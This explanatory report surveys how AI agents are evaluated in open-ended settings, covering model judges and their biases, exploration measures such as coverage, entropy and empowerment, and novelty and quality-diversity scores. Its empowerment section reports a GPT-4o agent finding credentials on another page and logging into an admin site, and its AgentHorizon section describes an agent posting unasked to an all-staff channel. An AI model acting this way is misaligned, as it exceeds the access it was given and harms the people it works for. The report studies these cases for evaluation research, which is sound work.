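The judge in MCU, Zheng and colleagues' Minecraft framework, is GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images. Before it receives any video, the model writes criteria from the task description under six headings: task progress, control of actions, use of materials, efficiency, recognition of errors, and creativity. It then receives these criteria with one in every 30 frames of the video. Under each heading, it cites evidence from the frames, explains its assessment and chooses one of five levels, from "very poor" (0) to "excellent" (1). Zheng and colleagues compare two runs by comparing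 their scores. In early trials, the model judged less well without the criteria.

The game runs at 20 frames a second and the judge sees one frame in every 30, or one every 1.5 seconds. That is often enough to follow the construction of a wall, but the judge can miss a single blow at a villager if it falls between two frames.

Zheng and colleagues report 91.5% agreement between the model and people. Twenty experienced players compared pairs of runs, and the figure measures how well the model predicted which run they preferred, not how often it gave a run the same mark as a person. It is the average of the F1 scores for the six headings. F1 combines the share of the model's picks that were right with the share of the runs it should have picked that it did pick. Guessing would give about 50. The score is 84.0 on task progress, the heading closest to success. It reaches 100 for survival and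 exploration tasks but only 62 for crafting, where the outcome can depend on small details on the screen.

The comparison also excludes every pair that the players called a tie or "both bad", leaving 236 pairs. The BASALT judges often called draws, so this may have excluded many pairs, and judges are most likely to err on close calls.

A model can judge easy pairs accurately and still be of little use for training an agent. In the 2021 competition, Team NotYourRL trained a model to predict which of two clips was better. The team was short of time, so it labelled the pairs by rule, always ranking a human clip above an agent's, an agent's above a random one, and a later clip above an earlier one. The model predicted these labels more than 80% of the time on all four tasks. Yet when the team used the model to train an agent, the agent's behaviour did not visibly improve. Shah and colleagues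 suggest that the good and bad clips were easy to tell apart without revealing much about the task.

A better test of MCU's judge compares its marks for single runs with people's. On task progress, the correlation between the model and a person was 0.78, while that between two people was 0.83. On creativity, the figures were 0.63 and 0.69. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of marks rose and fell in perfect step.) The model therefore agreed with a person almost as well as a second person did, and people disagreed more about creativity than about progress. In a trial on 30 samples, the model was 8.1 times cheaper and 4.8 times faster than human judges. It seems a good choice for ranking many agents on short, visible tasks.

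### Can a model judge follow a long run?

Model judges do well on short outputs. In *ProMemAgent* (2026), a study of assistants that offer help unasked, GPT-5-mini agreed with two human annotators 95.3% of the time on average when judging single responses, while the annotators agreed with each other 93.9% of the time. A run of several hundred steps is harder to judge because the deciding evidence may be in one screenshot near the middle.

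Wang and colleagues measured the difference step by step. Their annotators spent more than 5,000 hours on 305 desktop tasks, marking which stage of the task each step aimed at, whether that stage was possible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the stage. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol do the same, which cost about $250 for the whole set. The table compares the model's F1 scores with those of a second person.

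| What the judge had to decide | GPT-5.6 Sol | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Which stage the step was aimed at | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Whether the stage was complete | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Whether the step made progress | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Whether the stage was possible at all | 61.9 | 91.6 |

The model was almost as good as a person at recognising a finished stage but much worse at recognising progress or a dead end. People marked a stage as impossible in 15.3% of cases and the model in only 5.1%, and letting it reason for longer made its judgements more optimistic. Wang and colleagues point out that these questions are partly matters of opinion. For example, people could reasonably disagree about whether a programmer who adds a feature and a bug in the same edit has made progress. But two people agreed with each other far more often than the model agreed with them, so ambiguity explains only part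 of the gap.

That is a problem for open-ended sandboxes, where the judge may have no finished product to recognise and has to rely on signs of progress.

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a harder test. People wrote pairs of nearly identical instructions for computer tasks and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Lù and colleagues then swapped the recordings, so each shows competent, finished work that fails to meet its new instruction. In one, someone designs a logo over 115 steps, recolours it and exports it correctly, but the logo contains a pentagon instead of the required triangle. The collection has 1,373 items, with a median length of 121 steps.

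Some judges received the whole run at once, while others could use software tools to search through it. These are some of the results on the harder items:

| Judge | Valid runs accepted | Failed runs rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5, whole run at once | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, whole run at once | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |
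| Qwen 3.6 27B, with tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |

The best of the eleven models averaged 80.9%, while a judge that always gave the same answer would average 50%. Tools raised GPT-5.5's score but lowered Qwen's.

The averages don't show how much an agent's score depends on the choice of judge. Suppose an agent truly succeeds in half of its runs, and the runs are as hard to judge as these. Its measured success rate would be about 41% if GPT-5.5 with tools were the judge, and about 66% if the judge were Qwen, given the whole run at once. That is a difference of 25 points for the same agent.

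Lù and colleagues sorted the failures into three types. The main judges were worst at identifying bad side effects, where the agent meets its goal but also does something harmful or unwanted. In one example, the recording shows the agent posting a project update to a company's all-staff channel, which the instruction had not asked for. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the agent's work, but GPT-5.5 did not.

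Some of this difficulty is by design. The failures are near misses rather than crashes or endless loops. Lù and colleagues also had three other models judge each item eight times each, and classed an item as hard if at least 6 of the 24 verdicts were wrong. On the easier items, the best judge averaged 96.0%. Newer models are now available and may judge better. But near misses are still a fair test, because as agents improve, more of their failures are likely to look like finished work.

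### Consistent judges can still be wrong

Running a model judge twice is an easy way to test its consistency, but it doesn't show whether the judge is right, since a judge that always chose the left-hand video in a side-by-side comparison would agree with itself every time. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a model judge agreed with itself 98.2% of the time on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs, but with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time. Some of those disagreements may have been the benchmark's errors, since rule-based checks also make mistakes. An earlier review of 1,302 web-agent runs found that such checks under-reported success.

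*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model judges on written answers. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave highly repeatable verdicts but strongly favoured the answer in one position. Qwen's preference was equivalent to choosing the same position about 69% of the time, when an unbiased judge would choose it 50% of the time. Evaluators can correct for this by showing the judge every pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no such bias, so evaluators cannot assume that all models share it. Earlier studies had found that a preference for longer answers was common, but it was very small in all 21 judges.

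Norman and colleagues also object to raw agreement as a measure, because two judges will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With two equally common answers, pₑ is 0.5, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired answers, Norman and colleagues found that 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. Part of the difference between 0.70 and 0.48 probably comes from ties, which their raw agreement figure leaves out, as MCU's does.

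*BabelJudge* (2026) lists three biases specific to judging long runs: preferring the longer run even when the extra steps add nothing, overlooking a call to a tool that doesn't exist, and overlooking wrong values passed to a real one. To expose these biases, the evaluator takes a correct run, damages a copy in a known way, and checks whether the judge prefers the original.

The wording of the question also matters. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) reports that models recognised useful actions they would have overlooked when acting themselves, provided they saw the whole run and were asked whether each action helped achieve the goal. That works for scoring finished runs, but a judge that must intervene during a run can see only what has happened so far.

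### The errors that people share

Model judges are usually checked against human judges, who have several of the same faults. Human judges struggle to separate agents that behave alike, as the draws and unstable rankings of 2021 showed. They agree less about creativity than about progress. Some answer carelessly, so the BASALT organisers had to discard 12% of the answers they had paid for. Human judges may also be too kind. Most of their written justifications in 2022 were positive, even in comparisons involving the random agent. Milani and colleagues suspect social influence, since the judges knew they were ranking players in a competition.

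People also find long runs hard to judge. For *AgentHorizon*, trained annotators recorded 850 runs that were meant to satisfy their instructions. Reviewers had doubts about many of them and could not resolve their concerns about 327 (38%), even after arbitration. Lù and colleagues excluded those from the set of valid runs. They did not measure how often independent reviewers agreed, so nobody knows how high a careful person would score on their test.

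Human and machine judges both need the instruction to tell whether a run succeeded. When Lù and colleagues withheld it from Qwen 3.6 27B, the model rated 98.9% of the runs successful, whether or not they had met their original instructions. Almost all of them looked like finished work, and the model had no other evidence to judge by. A person watching the same recordings would have no better way to tell that a pentagon should have been a triangle. Judges have the same problem in a sandbox with no task, unless an evaluator gives them narrower questions, such as which house looks better or whether anyone damaged the village.

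## Does exploring widely show that an agent is capable?

An evaluator can measure exploration without a task description by recording where the agent went, what it observed and what it did. The usual measures reliably detect an agent that does nothing, but an agent that presses buttons at random can score well on them. Wide exploration is therefore good evidence of ability mainly in worlds where reaching anything new takes skill.

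### Coverage, entropy, information gain and empowerment

Coverage is the share of the places, items or actions in a world that an agent has reached or used:

coverage = number reached / number available

The evaluator therefore needs a complete list of what is available, which is easy to get for a small village but impossible for the internet. A brief look at a place also counts as much as a long visit.

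Entropy measures how widely and evenly an agent spreads its time. If pᵢ is the share of its time that the agent spends in place i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the result is in bits. An agent that divides its time evenly among n places has an entropy of log₂ n. If all three agents in the invented village divide their time evenly among the places they visit, they score as follows:

| Agent | Places visited | Coverage | Entropy |
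|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 2 of 8 | 25% | 1 bit |
| Wanderer | 8 of 8 | 100% | 3 bits |
| Idler | 1 of 8 | 12.5% | 0 bits |

An agent can have high coverage but low entropy. If the wanderer spent 93% of its time in one place and 1% in each of the others, its coverage would still be 100%, but its entropy would drop to about 0.56 bits, below the builder's.

Information gain is the amount by which experience improves the agent's model of the world:

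information gain = H(model before) − H(model after)

Here H is the agent's uncertainty about how the world works. Suppose one of four keys opens the village mill and the agent thinks each is equally likely, so its uncertainty is 2 bits. If the first key it tries opens the door, it gains 2 bits of information, and trying the same key again gains it nothing. We can't calculate information gain for the three agents in the village example, because it depends on what each of them already knew.

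Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions determine what it will observe next. With A for the action, O for the current observation and O′ for the next one, it is

I(A; O′ | O) = H(A | O) − H(A | O, O′)

In words, this is how much knowing the result helps you guess the agent's action. If an agent at a crossroads chooses equally often among four paths to four different places, it has 2 bits of empowerment, because the destination reveals the path. If all four paths led back to the crossroads, it would have none. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes empowerment as a combination of control and variety.

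Researchers use two versions of empowerment. The original takes the highest value that any mix of actions could produce, so it measures the options an agent has. The second measures the options the agent uses. An agent that stands idle at the crossroads has 2 bits of empowerment under the original definition and 0 under the second.

### The test by Matusch, Ba and Hafner

Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) tested these measures most directly, in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*. They recorded agents playing games, calculated the measures from the recordings, and checked whether agents that scored high on them also played well or played like humans. This let them compare measures without training a new agent for each one.

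The study compared seven agents. One, PPO, learned from the game's score. Two curiosity-driven algorithms, ICM and RND, each appeared in two versions, one trained on curiosity alone and the other on curiosity plus the score. Of the other two agents, one acted at random and one did nothing. All seven played three Atari games (Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge) for 100 million frames each. All but the ICM agents also ran for 12 million frames on a tree-chopping task in Minecraft.

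To make the calculations manageable, Matusch and colleagues shrank every image to 8 by 8 grey squares with four brightness levels and gave each distinct result a number. They then counted how often each action in each image led to each following image. All three measures came from these counts:

- For entropy, they used the spread of images the agent saw, since they had no list of places.
- For information gain, they started from the belief that any image was equally likely to come next, then updated it once for each distinct transition. Repeats added nothing, because the games are nearly deterministic.
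- For empowerment, they used the version based on the actions an agent actually takes, looking one step ahead.

The measure of similarity to human play was the number of distinct images that both the agent and human players saw, divided by the number that either saw. The correlations cover 26 agent-game pairs.

| Measure | Correlation with similarity to human play | Correlation with task reward |
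|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the images seen | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Entropy and information gain correlated more strongly with similarity to human play than task reward did, whose correlation was 0.67. They were also almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.95 between them. Empowerment was more distinct, with a correlation of 0.66 with entropy and 0.55 with information gain.

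The link with task reward varied greatly between games. Entropy had a correlation of 0.85 with reward in Breakout, where a good player keeps producing new images by clearing blocks, but only 0.19 in Montezuma's Revenge, where points depend on long, exact sequences of actions. The RND agent that also learned from the score earned by far the most points there, but the RND agent driven by curiosity alone had higher entropy. The ICM agent driven by curiosity alone had the highest empowerment but scored practically nothing.

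The 0.98 correlation between entropy and reward in Minecraft is weak evidence of a link, because it comes almost entirely from the agent that did nothing. The other four agents earned about the same tiny reward, and the published figures for those four give a slightly negative correlation. The random agent had the highest entropy and information gain of all five agents, because swinging the camera around produces many different images. Its empowerment was the lowest of the four active agents, at 0.08 compared with 0.34 for the highest.

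The results for human-like play also call for some caution. Entropy and the similarity measure both depend on how many different images an agent saw, which may account for part of the 0.89 correlation between them. With another measure of similarity, the correlation fell to 0.77. Matusch and colleagues also did not know what instructions the human players had received. The method of calculation matters a lot too. When they counted every repeated transition towards information gain, its correlation with task reward went from 0.49 to −0.44.

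### Later tests with people and language models

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), Lidayan, Du and colleagues looked at the same three quantities in a simplified version of Crafter, the survival game with a list of achievements. They let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play for up to 20 minutes. The players learned what the buttons did but had no assigned goal and saw no score.

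People with higher entropy and empowerment tended to unlock more achievements. Information gain was not linked to achievements, perhaps because a player can raise it by trying every button everywhere, even though most do nothing. This only partly replicates the earlier study, because Lidayan and colleagues used different formulas and described each state by its contents instead of a shrunken image. Their empowerment measure also adds up the values for all states, so it probably increases with breadth as well as control.

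An agent rewarded for achievements did better than two curiosity-driven agents on most exploration scores. Some skilled human players advanced far along one line of achievements, while others made many separate discoveries. Among adults, the two kinds of progress were not significantly correlated.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, make a stronger case for empowerment. If every state of a world were equally likely to be somebody's goal, an agent with more control over which state it ends up in should do better on average. They estimate that control from text by training a small network to match observations with later ones, both with and without knowledge of the agent's action. Their estimate is how much knowing the action improves the matching.

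They then compared several measures with task reward on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs.

| Measure | Correlation on WebArena | Correlation on τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Entropy of states visited | 0.16 | −0.71 |
| State coverage | −0.04 | −0.20 |

The τ-bench column is based on only six data points, but its negative numbers have a clear cause. Weak models made up invalid commands and received many different error messages, which counted as variety.

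In the retail half of τ-bench, those errors raised the estimated empowerment of the weak models too. On the simulated copy of Reddit, Qwen2.5-32B went to outside websites in about 40% of its runs. It gained plenty of control over where it went but failed most of its tasks, so an agent can have a lot of control without having the kind its tasks require.

The measure may be more useful for finding moments that deserve a closer look. When Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a simulated shop's admin site, GPT-4o found the credentials on another page and logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment rose when it typed a valid password but stayed low if the password was invalid. An evaluator could use these jumps to spot an agent gaining access, without listing every kind of access beforehand.

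### The noisy-television problem

ICM and RND, the two curiosity-driven algorithms, reward an agent for finding input that it predicts badly. This usually pushes it towards unfamiliar places. But suppose one house in the village contains a television that shows random static. The agent can never learn to predict the next image, so it can collect reward indefinitely by watching the television instead of exploring. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) calls robust exploration despite such distractions an open problem, although researchers have known about the difficulty since the early 1990s.

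Randomness is a bigger problem for exploration when the agent can trigger it. *CIG* (2026) tests exploration methods in worlds where a particular action changes part of the picture at random. In one, the agent is supposed to explore combinations of buttons, but pressing the centre button also changes a colour. An agent that seeks prediction error can keep pressing that button forever and never try the other combinations.

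Information gain avoids this problem because it separates what is unpredictable from what the agent can still learn. Suppose an agent watches a fair coin and initially considers every possible bias equally likely. It can never predict the flips, so each one stays about 1 bit uncertain, but it learns less and less about the coin's bias. The first flip gives it about 0.28 bits of information about the bias. After a hundred flips, the next one gives it about 0.007 bits.

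Information gain is hard to calculate exactly in a rich world, so *Beyond Noisy-TVs* instead rewards learning progress, which is how much the agent's predictions improve. An agent can't get better at predicting static, so watching it earns no lasting reward. In the paper's theoretical analysis, this reward rises and falls with information gain.

The remedy works only if the agent's model can represent that the input is random. Under Matusch and colleagues' measure, every new pattern of static would count as a new transition, and therefore as something learned. This is probably also why their random agent did so well in Minecraft. They suspect that its information gain would fall if similar views counted as the same.

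Entropy has the same weakness when an evaluator calculates it from the images an agent sees. An agent that stood still in front of the television would get a high score for those images, even though the entropy of its positions would be 0 bits.

### Exploration in software

An agent that works on a computer can explore the functions of a program. *Toward Autonomous UI Exploration* (Nica, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2025) introduces UIExplore-Bench, which places agents in a sandboxed copy of GitLab, a website where programmers store and manage code. Each agent takes 2,000 actions with no task other than exploring. Its score is the number of distinct functions that appear along the way, divided by the average number that three people found in an hour. Similar items count as one function, so a hundred links to different projects add only one to the count.

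The site has three versions. The abundant version is full of projects, the moderate one has user accounts but no projects, and the sparse one has neither. The table gives scores for agents that could read the code behind each page, as a percentage of the human average.

| Agent | Abundant | Moderate | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clicking and scrolling | 44.1% | 17.4% | 3.7% |
| Following links, nearest first | 89.5% | 30.5% | 5.8% |
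| UIExplore-AlGo | 80.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% |

UIExplore-AlGo uses GPT-4o to propose larger steps, such as creating a project, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to carry them out. On the abundant site, it did worse than a simple rule for following links, and random clicking reached almost half the human average. Both simple methods failed on the sparse site, where an agent must register an account and create projects before most functions appear. Coverage was therefore much better evidence of skill on the sparse site than on the abundant one.

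Likewise, if all 8 places in the village are open to anyone who walks in, visiting them all shows little more than that the wanderer can walk. It would show more if half of them were behind a locked gate and the wanderer had to fetch the key from the bottom of a well.

The main score also gives credit for functions that the agent saw but never acted on. A second score divides the number of distinct functions the agent acted on by the number of steps it took. On the abundant site, UIExplore-AlGo scored 34.2% on this second measure, compared with 16.8% for following links and 8.8% for random actions. On the main score, following links ranked above UIExplore-AlGo.

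These results come from one website and mostly from single runs. When Nica and colleagues repeated one setting three times, one run never created a project and did no better than the simple methods.

Code coverage avoids the need to decide what counts as a function. Software testers have long used it to find out which parts of a program have run. Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, use it to train and score JAMEL, an agent that explores web applications. They add up the lines, branches, statements and functions that have run at least once by step t, and call the total C(t). The reward is then

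rₜ = 1 if C(t) > C(t − 1), and 0 otherwise

An agent can't earn this reward by repeating the same behavior, because code counts as new only the first time it runs. The measure also handles a noisy television fairly well, since the program can soon draw more random pictures without running any new code.

JAMEL compresses each past step into a single unit of memory, so it can keep a long history using few input tokens (the units of text and images that a model processes). Tian and colleagues trained it on 86 applications and tested it for 50 steps on each of 10 others. On average, 20.7 of the 50 steps ran new code. An agent built on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which kept its full history and also received screenshots, averaged 20.9 but used almost 22 times as many input tokens. Two other small agents, which discarded or condensed parts of their history, averaged 8.4 and 5.9. Memory evidently helps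 exploration, because an agent needs a record of what it has already tried.

A step gets the same reward whether it runs one new line of code or opens a whole new part of the application. Opening a harmless menu could also get the same reward as pressing a button that deletes an account. Since JAMEL was trained on the same signal later used to score it, its score of 20.7 is evidence that it is good at triggering new code, which may or may not carry over to useful work.

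### When exploration helped with later tasks

If exploration is a sign of competence, what an agent finds should be useful for completing tasks. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Look Before You Leap*, using three text-based worlds involving household chores, science experiments and crafting. They let several models explore for up to 100 steps without a task and measured coverage with a list of checkpoints, such as locations and important objects. A small model, Qwen3-4B, then attempted tasks with and without a summary of what the explorer had found.

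| Explorer | Average coverage | Change in later task success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |

Thorough exploration improved performance on the tasks, while shallow exploration slightly hurt it. Ye and colleagues think incomplete or repetitive notes distracted the model doing the tasks. Among the three weakest explorers, extra coverage brought no benefit. The strongest explorers may also have written better summaries, so coverage may not explain all the gains.

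Training gives clearer evidence that learning to explore can improve an agent's competence, but also that a low coverage score doesn't show a lack of competence. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only to explore, with no reward for any task, its average success rate rose from 23.4% to 48.7%. Training it only on tasks raised its success rate to 73.9% but lowered its coverage from 28.5% to 18.8%. Mixing the two kinds of training worked best, with a success rate of 77.2%, or 79.5% when the agent could explore before starting.

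The checkpoints also reflect a judgement about what matters, since they represent things a competent explorer should discover. They are closer to a task list than to a count of every place in the world. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) makes a similar point, that coverage helps only if it concentrates on states that matter for success.

An agent can explore widely without skill. *State2State* (2026) uses random actions to collect varied situations for training, partly because they take little compute and partly because a language model may drift towards situations that resemble human tasks. A more purposeful explorer could therefore cover less than a random one.

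Agents can also complete tasks without learning much about their surroundings. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks in 30 text-based worlds and then quizzed them on where things were, which rooms connected and which doors were locked. GPT-5.1 completed 68.8% of the tasks and got 50.2% of the quiz right, while Qwen3-32B completed 34.4% and got 58.6% right. However, an agent that has seen little can still earn marks by recognising what it doesn't know, because the correct response is that a question can't be answered when the agent's run could not have revealed the fact.

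An agent can find something useful without using it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) hid complete solutions inside the environments of three sets of computer tasks. One set was AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps. In 97.5% of its runs there, the model gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that would display the solution, but it used the command in 0.5% of runs. On a set of command-line tasks, three models found the solution file in about 80% of runs and opened or ran it in 37% to 50%.

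Engländer and colleagues attribute this to a lack of curiosity, but an agent might also leave an answer key alone because using it looks like cheating. Their explanation has some support, because they also found that telling agents to explore before acting raised success on the original tasks, which had no planted answers, by about 2.6 percentage points on average.

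## Is new behaviour worth measuring for its own sake?

Novelty measures how much a run differs from earlier runs, so unlike coverage, it doesn't require a list of what the world contains. Researchers developed novelty measures mainly to guide searches, and found that rewarding programs for new behaviour sometimes solved problems that rewarding progress towards a solution did not. Novelty works less well as a grade for a finished agent, because being different is easy and the evaluator decides which differences count.

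### Distance from earlier runs

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, set out the standard method, called novelty search. It reduces each run to a behaviour descriptor, a few numbers that make runs comparable, and keeps an archive of the descriptors of past runs that were unusual in their time. The novelty of a new run is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours in the archive:

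ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the new run's descriptor, μ₁ to μₖ are the k closest descriptors in the archive, and dist is the distance measure the evaluator chooses. If the result is above a set threshold, the new run joins the archive.

In the invented village, the descriptor is the number of places visited. The archive holds four earlier runs, which visited 1, 2, 2 and 3 places, and k is 2.

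| Agent | Places visited | Two smallest distances | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanderer | 8 | 5 and 6 | 5.5 |
| Idler | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 |
| Builder | 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The idler beats the builder because only one earlier run stayed in a single place, while two visited exactly two places.

The ranking changes if the descriptor is the number of achievements completed. Suppose the four archived runs completed 0, 0, 0 and 1 achievements. The builder completes 2, so its two smallest distances are 1 and 2, and it scores 1.5. A typical wanderer run also completes 2 and scores the same, while the idler scores 0. The builder moves from last place to joint first, although its behaviour is the same.

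Novelty scores also fall when behaviour is repeated. When the descriptor is places visited, the wanderer's first run scores 5.5. Once that run is in the archive, an identical second run scores 2.5, and a third scores 0. Evaluators comparing agents therefore have to score them all against the same archive, or the agent that goes first will have an advantage.

### The maze and the stepping stones

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, and an evolutionary algorithm bred the networks by copying high scorers with random changes. One version scored robots by how close they ended up to the goal, another scored them by the novelty of their final position, and a third assigned scores at random.

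The harder of the two mazes had dead ends close to the goal. A robot could reach the goal only by first moving away from it, so a search that rewarded closeness tended to get stuck. Researchers call such problems deceptive.

| What the search rewarded | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|
| Novelty of final position | 39 of 40 runs |
| Closeness to the goal | 3 of 40 runs |
| Nothing (random scores) | 4 of 40 runs |

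In the easier maze, rewarding novelty and rewarding closeness both worked every time, but novelty needed about a third as many trials.

Lehman and Stanley (2011) explain this result in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* by arguing that the stepping stones to an ambitious goal seldom resemble the goal. Humans, for instance, look nothing like their flatworm ancestors. Another of their examples is Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolve pictures by choosing which ones have offspring. Visitors have produced recognisable cars, faces and butterflies, but the pictures shortly before them usually did not look like the final object. When researchers made some of these pictures the target, the same algorithm could not reliably evolve them again. If nobody can recognise the stepping stones in advance, it may be better to keep anything new and see where it leads.

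This is a good argument against relying only on closeness to a goal. It is a weaker argument for novelty, because the examples all come from searches that turned out well and leave out the strange ideas that led nowhere. The maze result also concerns the search as a whole, and a single robot's novelty score did not show whether it was on the way to a solution. A successful search of the hard maze took about 35,000 trials on average, and most of the robots that scored well on novelty along the way had ended up somewhere new but useless.

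### The descriptor decides the result

Novelty search in the maze tolerated some changes to the descriptor. It still worked when Lehman and Stanley recorded 200 positions along each robot's route, and even when they recorded only which quarter of the maze the robot ended in. But when the descriptor was the robot's distance from the goal, the success rate fell to 11 runs in 40. Two robots on opposite sides of the goal could then count as identical, so a promising new route could get the same descriptor as a known dead end.

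Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, found a larger effect in much harder mazes. Every method they tried made more progress than a search that rewarded only closeness to the goal when the descriptor was the robot's final position, but did worse than that search when the descriptor was the direction the robot mostly faced during each fifth of the run. A robot can face every combination of directions without making progress through the maze.

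That comparison was possible only because the mazes had a goal. In a sandbox without one, an evaluator has no independent way to tell whether the descriptor was a bad choice. *Agent Spaces* (2021), a theoretical paper, objects to novelty search because its results depend on a subjective choice of what to record.

A program can take over part of the choice. *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (2019) used a method that compresses raw observations into a few numbers and uses them as the descriptor. In two experiments, robots discovered a wide range of behaviours, similar to those found with hand-made descriptors. But somebody still has to choose which observations go into the program. If the only input is video of the village square, the descriptor will not capture what happens to the crops.

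### Asking for variety and quality together

Quality-diversity methods reward an agent for being good at something unusual. The simplest is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe with the example of robot design. The user picks a measure of quality, such as speed, and a few features of interest, such as height and weight. These features form a grid, with one cell for tall heavy robots, another for tall light ones, and so on. The algorithm then works as follows:

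1. It generates some random designs, tests them, and puts each in the cell that matches its features.
2. It picks an occupied cell at random, makes a slightly altered copy of the design there, and tests the copy.
3. It puts the copy in the matching cell if that cell is empty or if the copy is better than the current occupant, which it then discards.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until time runs out.

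The result is a map of the best design found for each combination of features. A slow robot stays on the map if it is the fastest one found for its height and weight.

The QD-score adds up the quality of the occupants:

QD-score = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₜ

Here Qᵢ is the highest quality found in cell i, and an empty cell counts as 0. The village could have eight cells, one for each number of places a run can visit, from 1 to 8, with quality measured by the number of achievements completed. The builder scores 2 in one cell. If the wanderer's successes are independent of one another, about one run in 16 completes all 4 achievements, so over many runs it scores 4 in another cell. The idler fills a third cell but adds nothing to the total. Together, the three agents score 6 out of a possible 32.

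This fixes the result in which standing still scored higher than building. But the score keeps only the best run in each cell, so the wanderer's rare perfect run counts for more than the builder's consistent success. Extra runs can raise the score but never lower it, so a fair comparison requires the same number of runs for each agent.

Quality can make a big difference to the total. In the easiest maze that Pugh and colleagues used, there were 1,024 cells and a perfect score was 1,024,000. Three runs of MAP-Elites filled every cell but scored only about 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000, because many cells held robots that never left the main trap. All three runs would have had perfect scores if only the number of behaviours had counted.

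The grid lines are another arbitrary choice. Two almost identical runs can fall on opposite sides of a line and count as different, while two less similar runs share a cell. Kent, Branke and Mouret (2022) proposed alternative scores that do not divide the descriptor space into cells. These avoid the grid-line problem, but the evaluator still has to choose the features and define quality. An open-ended sandbox has no built-in definition of quality, so a quality-diversity score needs a definition from a task list or a judge.

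### Does the system keep producing new things?

The scores described so far apply to single runs or collections of runs. Artificial life researchers, who build simulated worlds of evolving creatures, are more interested in whether a system keeps producing new things.

In 1991, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed an early measure called evolutionary activity. It gives each new component of a system, such as a gene, a counter that rises for as long as the component survives. Comparing the counts with those expected under random selection helps separate useful components from lucky ones. Bedau and colleagues later used this idea to build a test that sorts systems by whether useful new components keep appearing. As Lehman and Stanley report, a simulated world called Geb passed the test but did not seem to approach the diversity or complexity of nature, which many researchers had hoped to see.

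A more recent measure, ANNECS (accumulated number of novel environments created and solved), counts challenges instead of genes. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for a program that invents obstacle courses and trains simulated two-legged walkers to cross them. A new course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard, when created, for the walkers produced so far, including retired ones, and if the program eventually solves it. The second condition excludes impossible courses.

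Over 60,000 rounds, the original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 because the program could vary only a few kinds of obstacle, such as stumps and gaps. Enhanced POET could generate terrain of almost any shape, and its count kept rising almost steadily, though a little more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses, which took longer to solve. The count alone can't confirm this, because it would also rise more slowly if the program were running out of new courses to generate.

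Enhanced POET also recognises new kinds of course without a hand-made descriptor. It ranks the walkers by how well they do on each course and compares the rankings. A walker that holds one leg in the air wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first among high stumps. If a course produces an unfamiliar ranking, it probably poses a new kind of problem. An evaluator could choose sandbox tasks the same way, by looking for tasks that put agents in a different order. The method needs a score on each course, though, and the walkers' score was based on moving quickly from left to right.

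The definition of open-endedness from Hughes and colleagues, under which output must be both novel and learnable to an observer, does not require a task. The observer watches a series of items, such as an agent's successive runs, and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items, and let E stand for the expected value. The series is novel if, for any t and any later T, there is a still later item T′ with

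E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words, however much the observer has seen so far, harder surprises lie further ahead. The series is learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

so that seeing more of the series always makes a given later item easier to predict.

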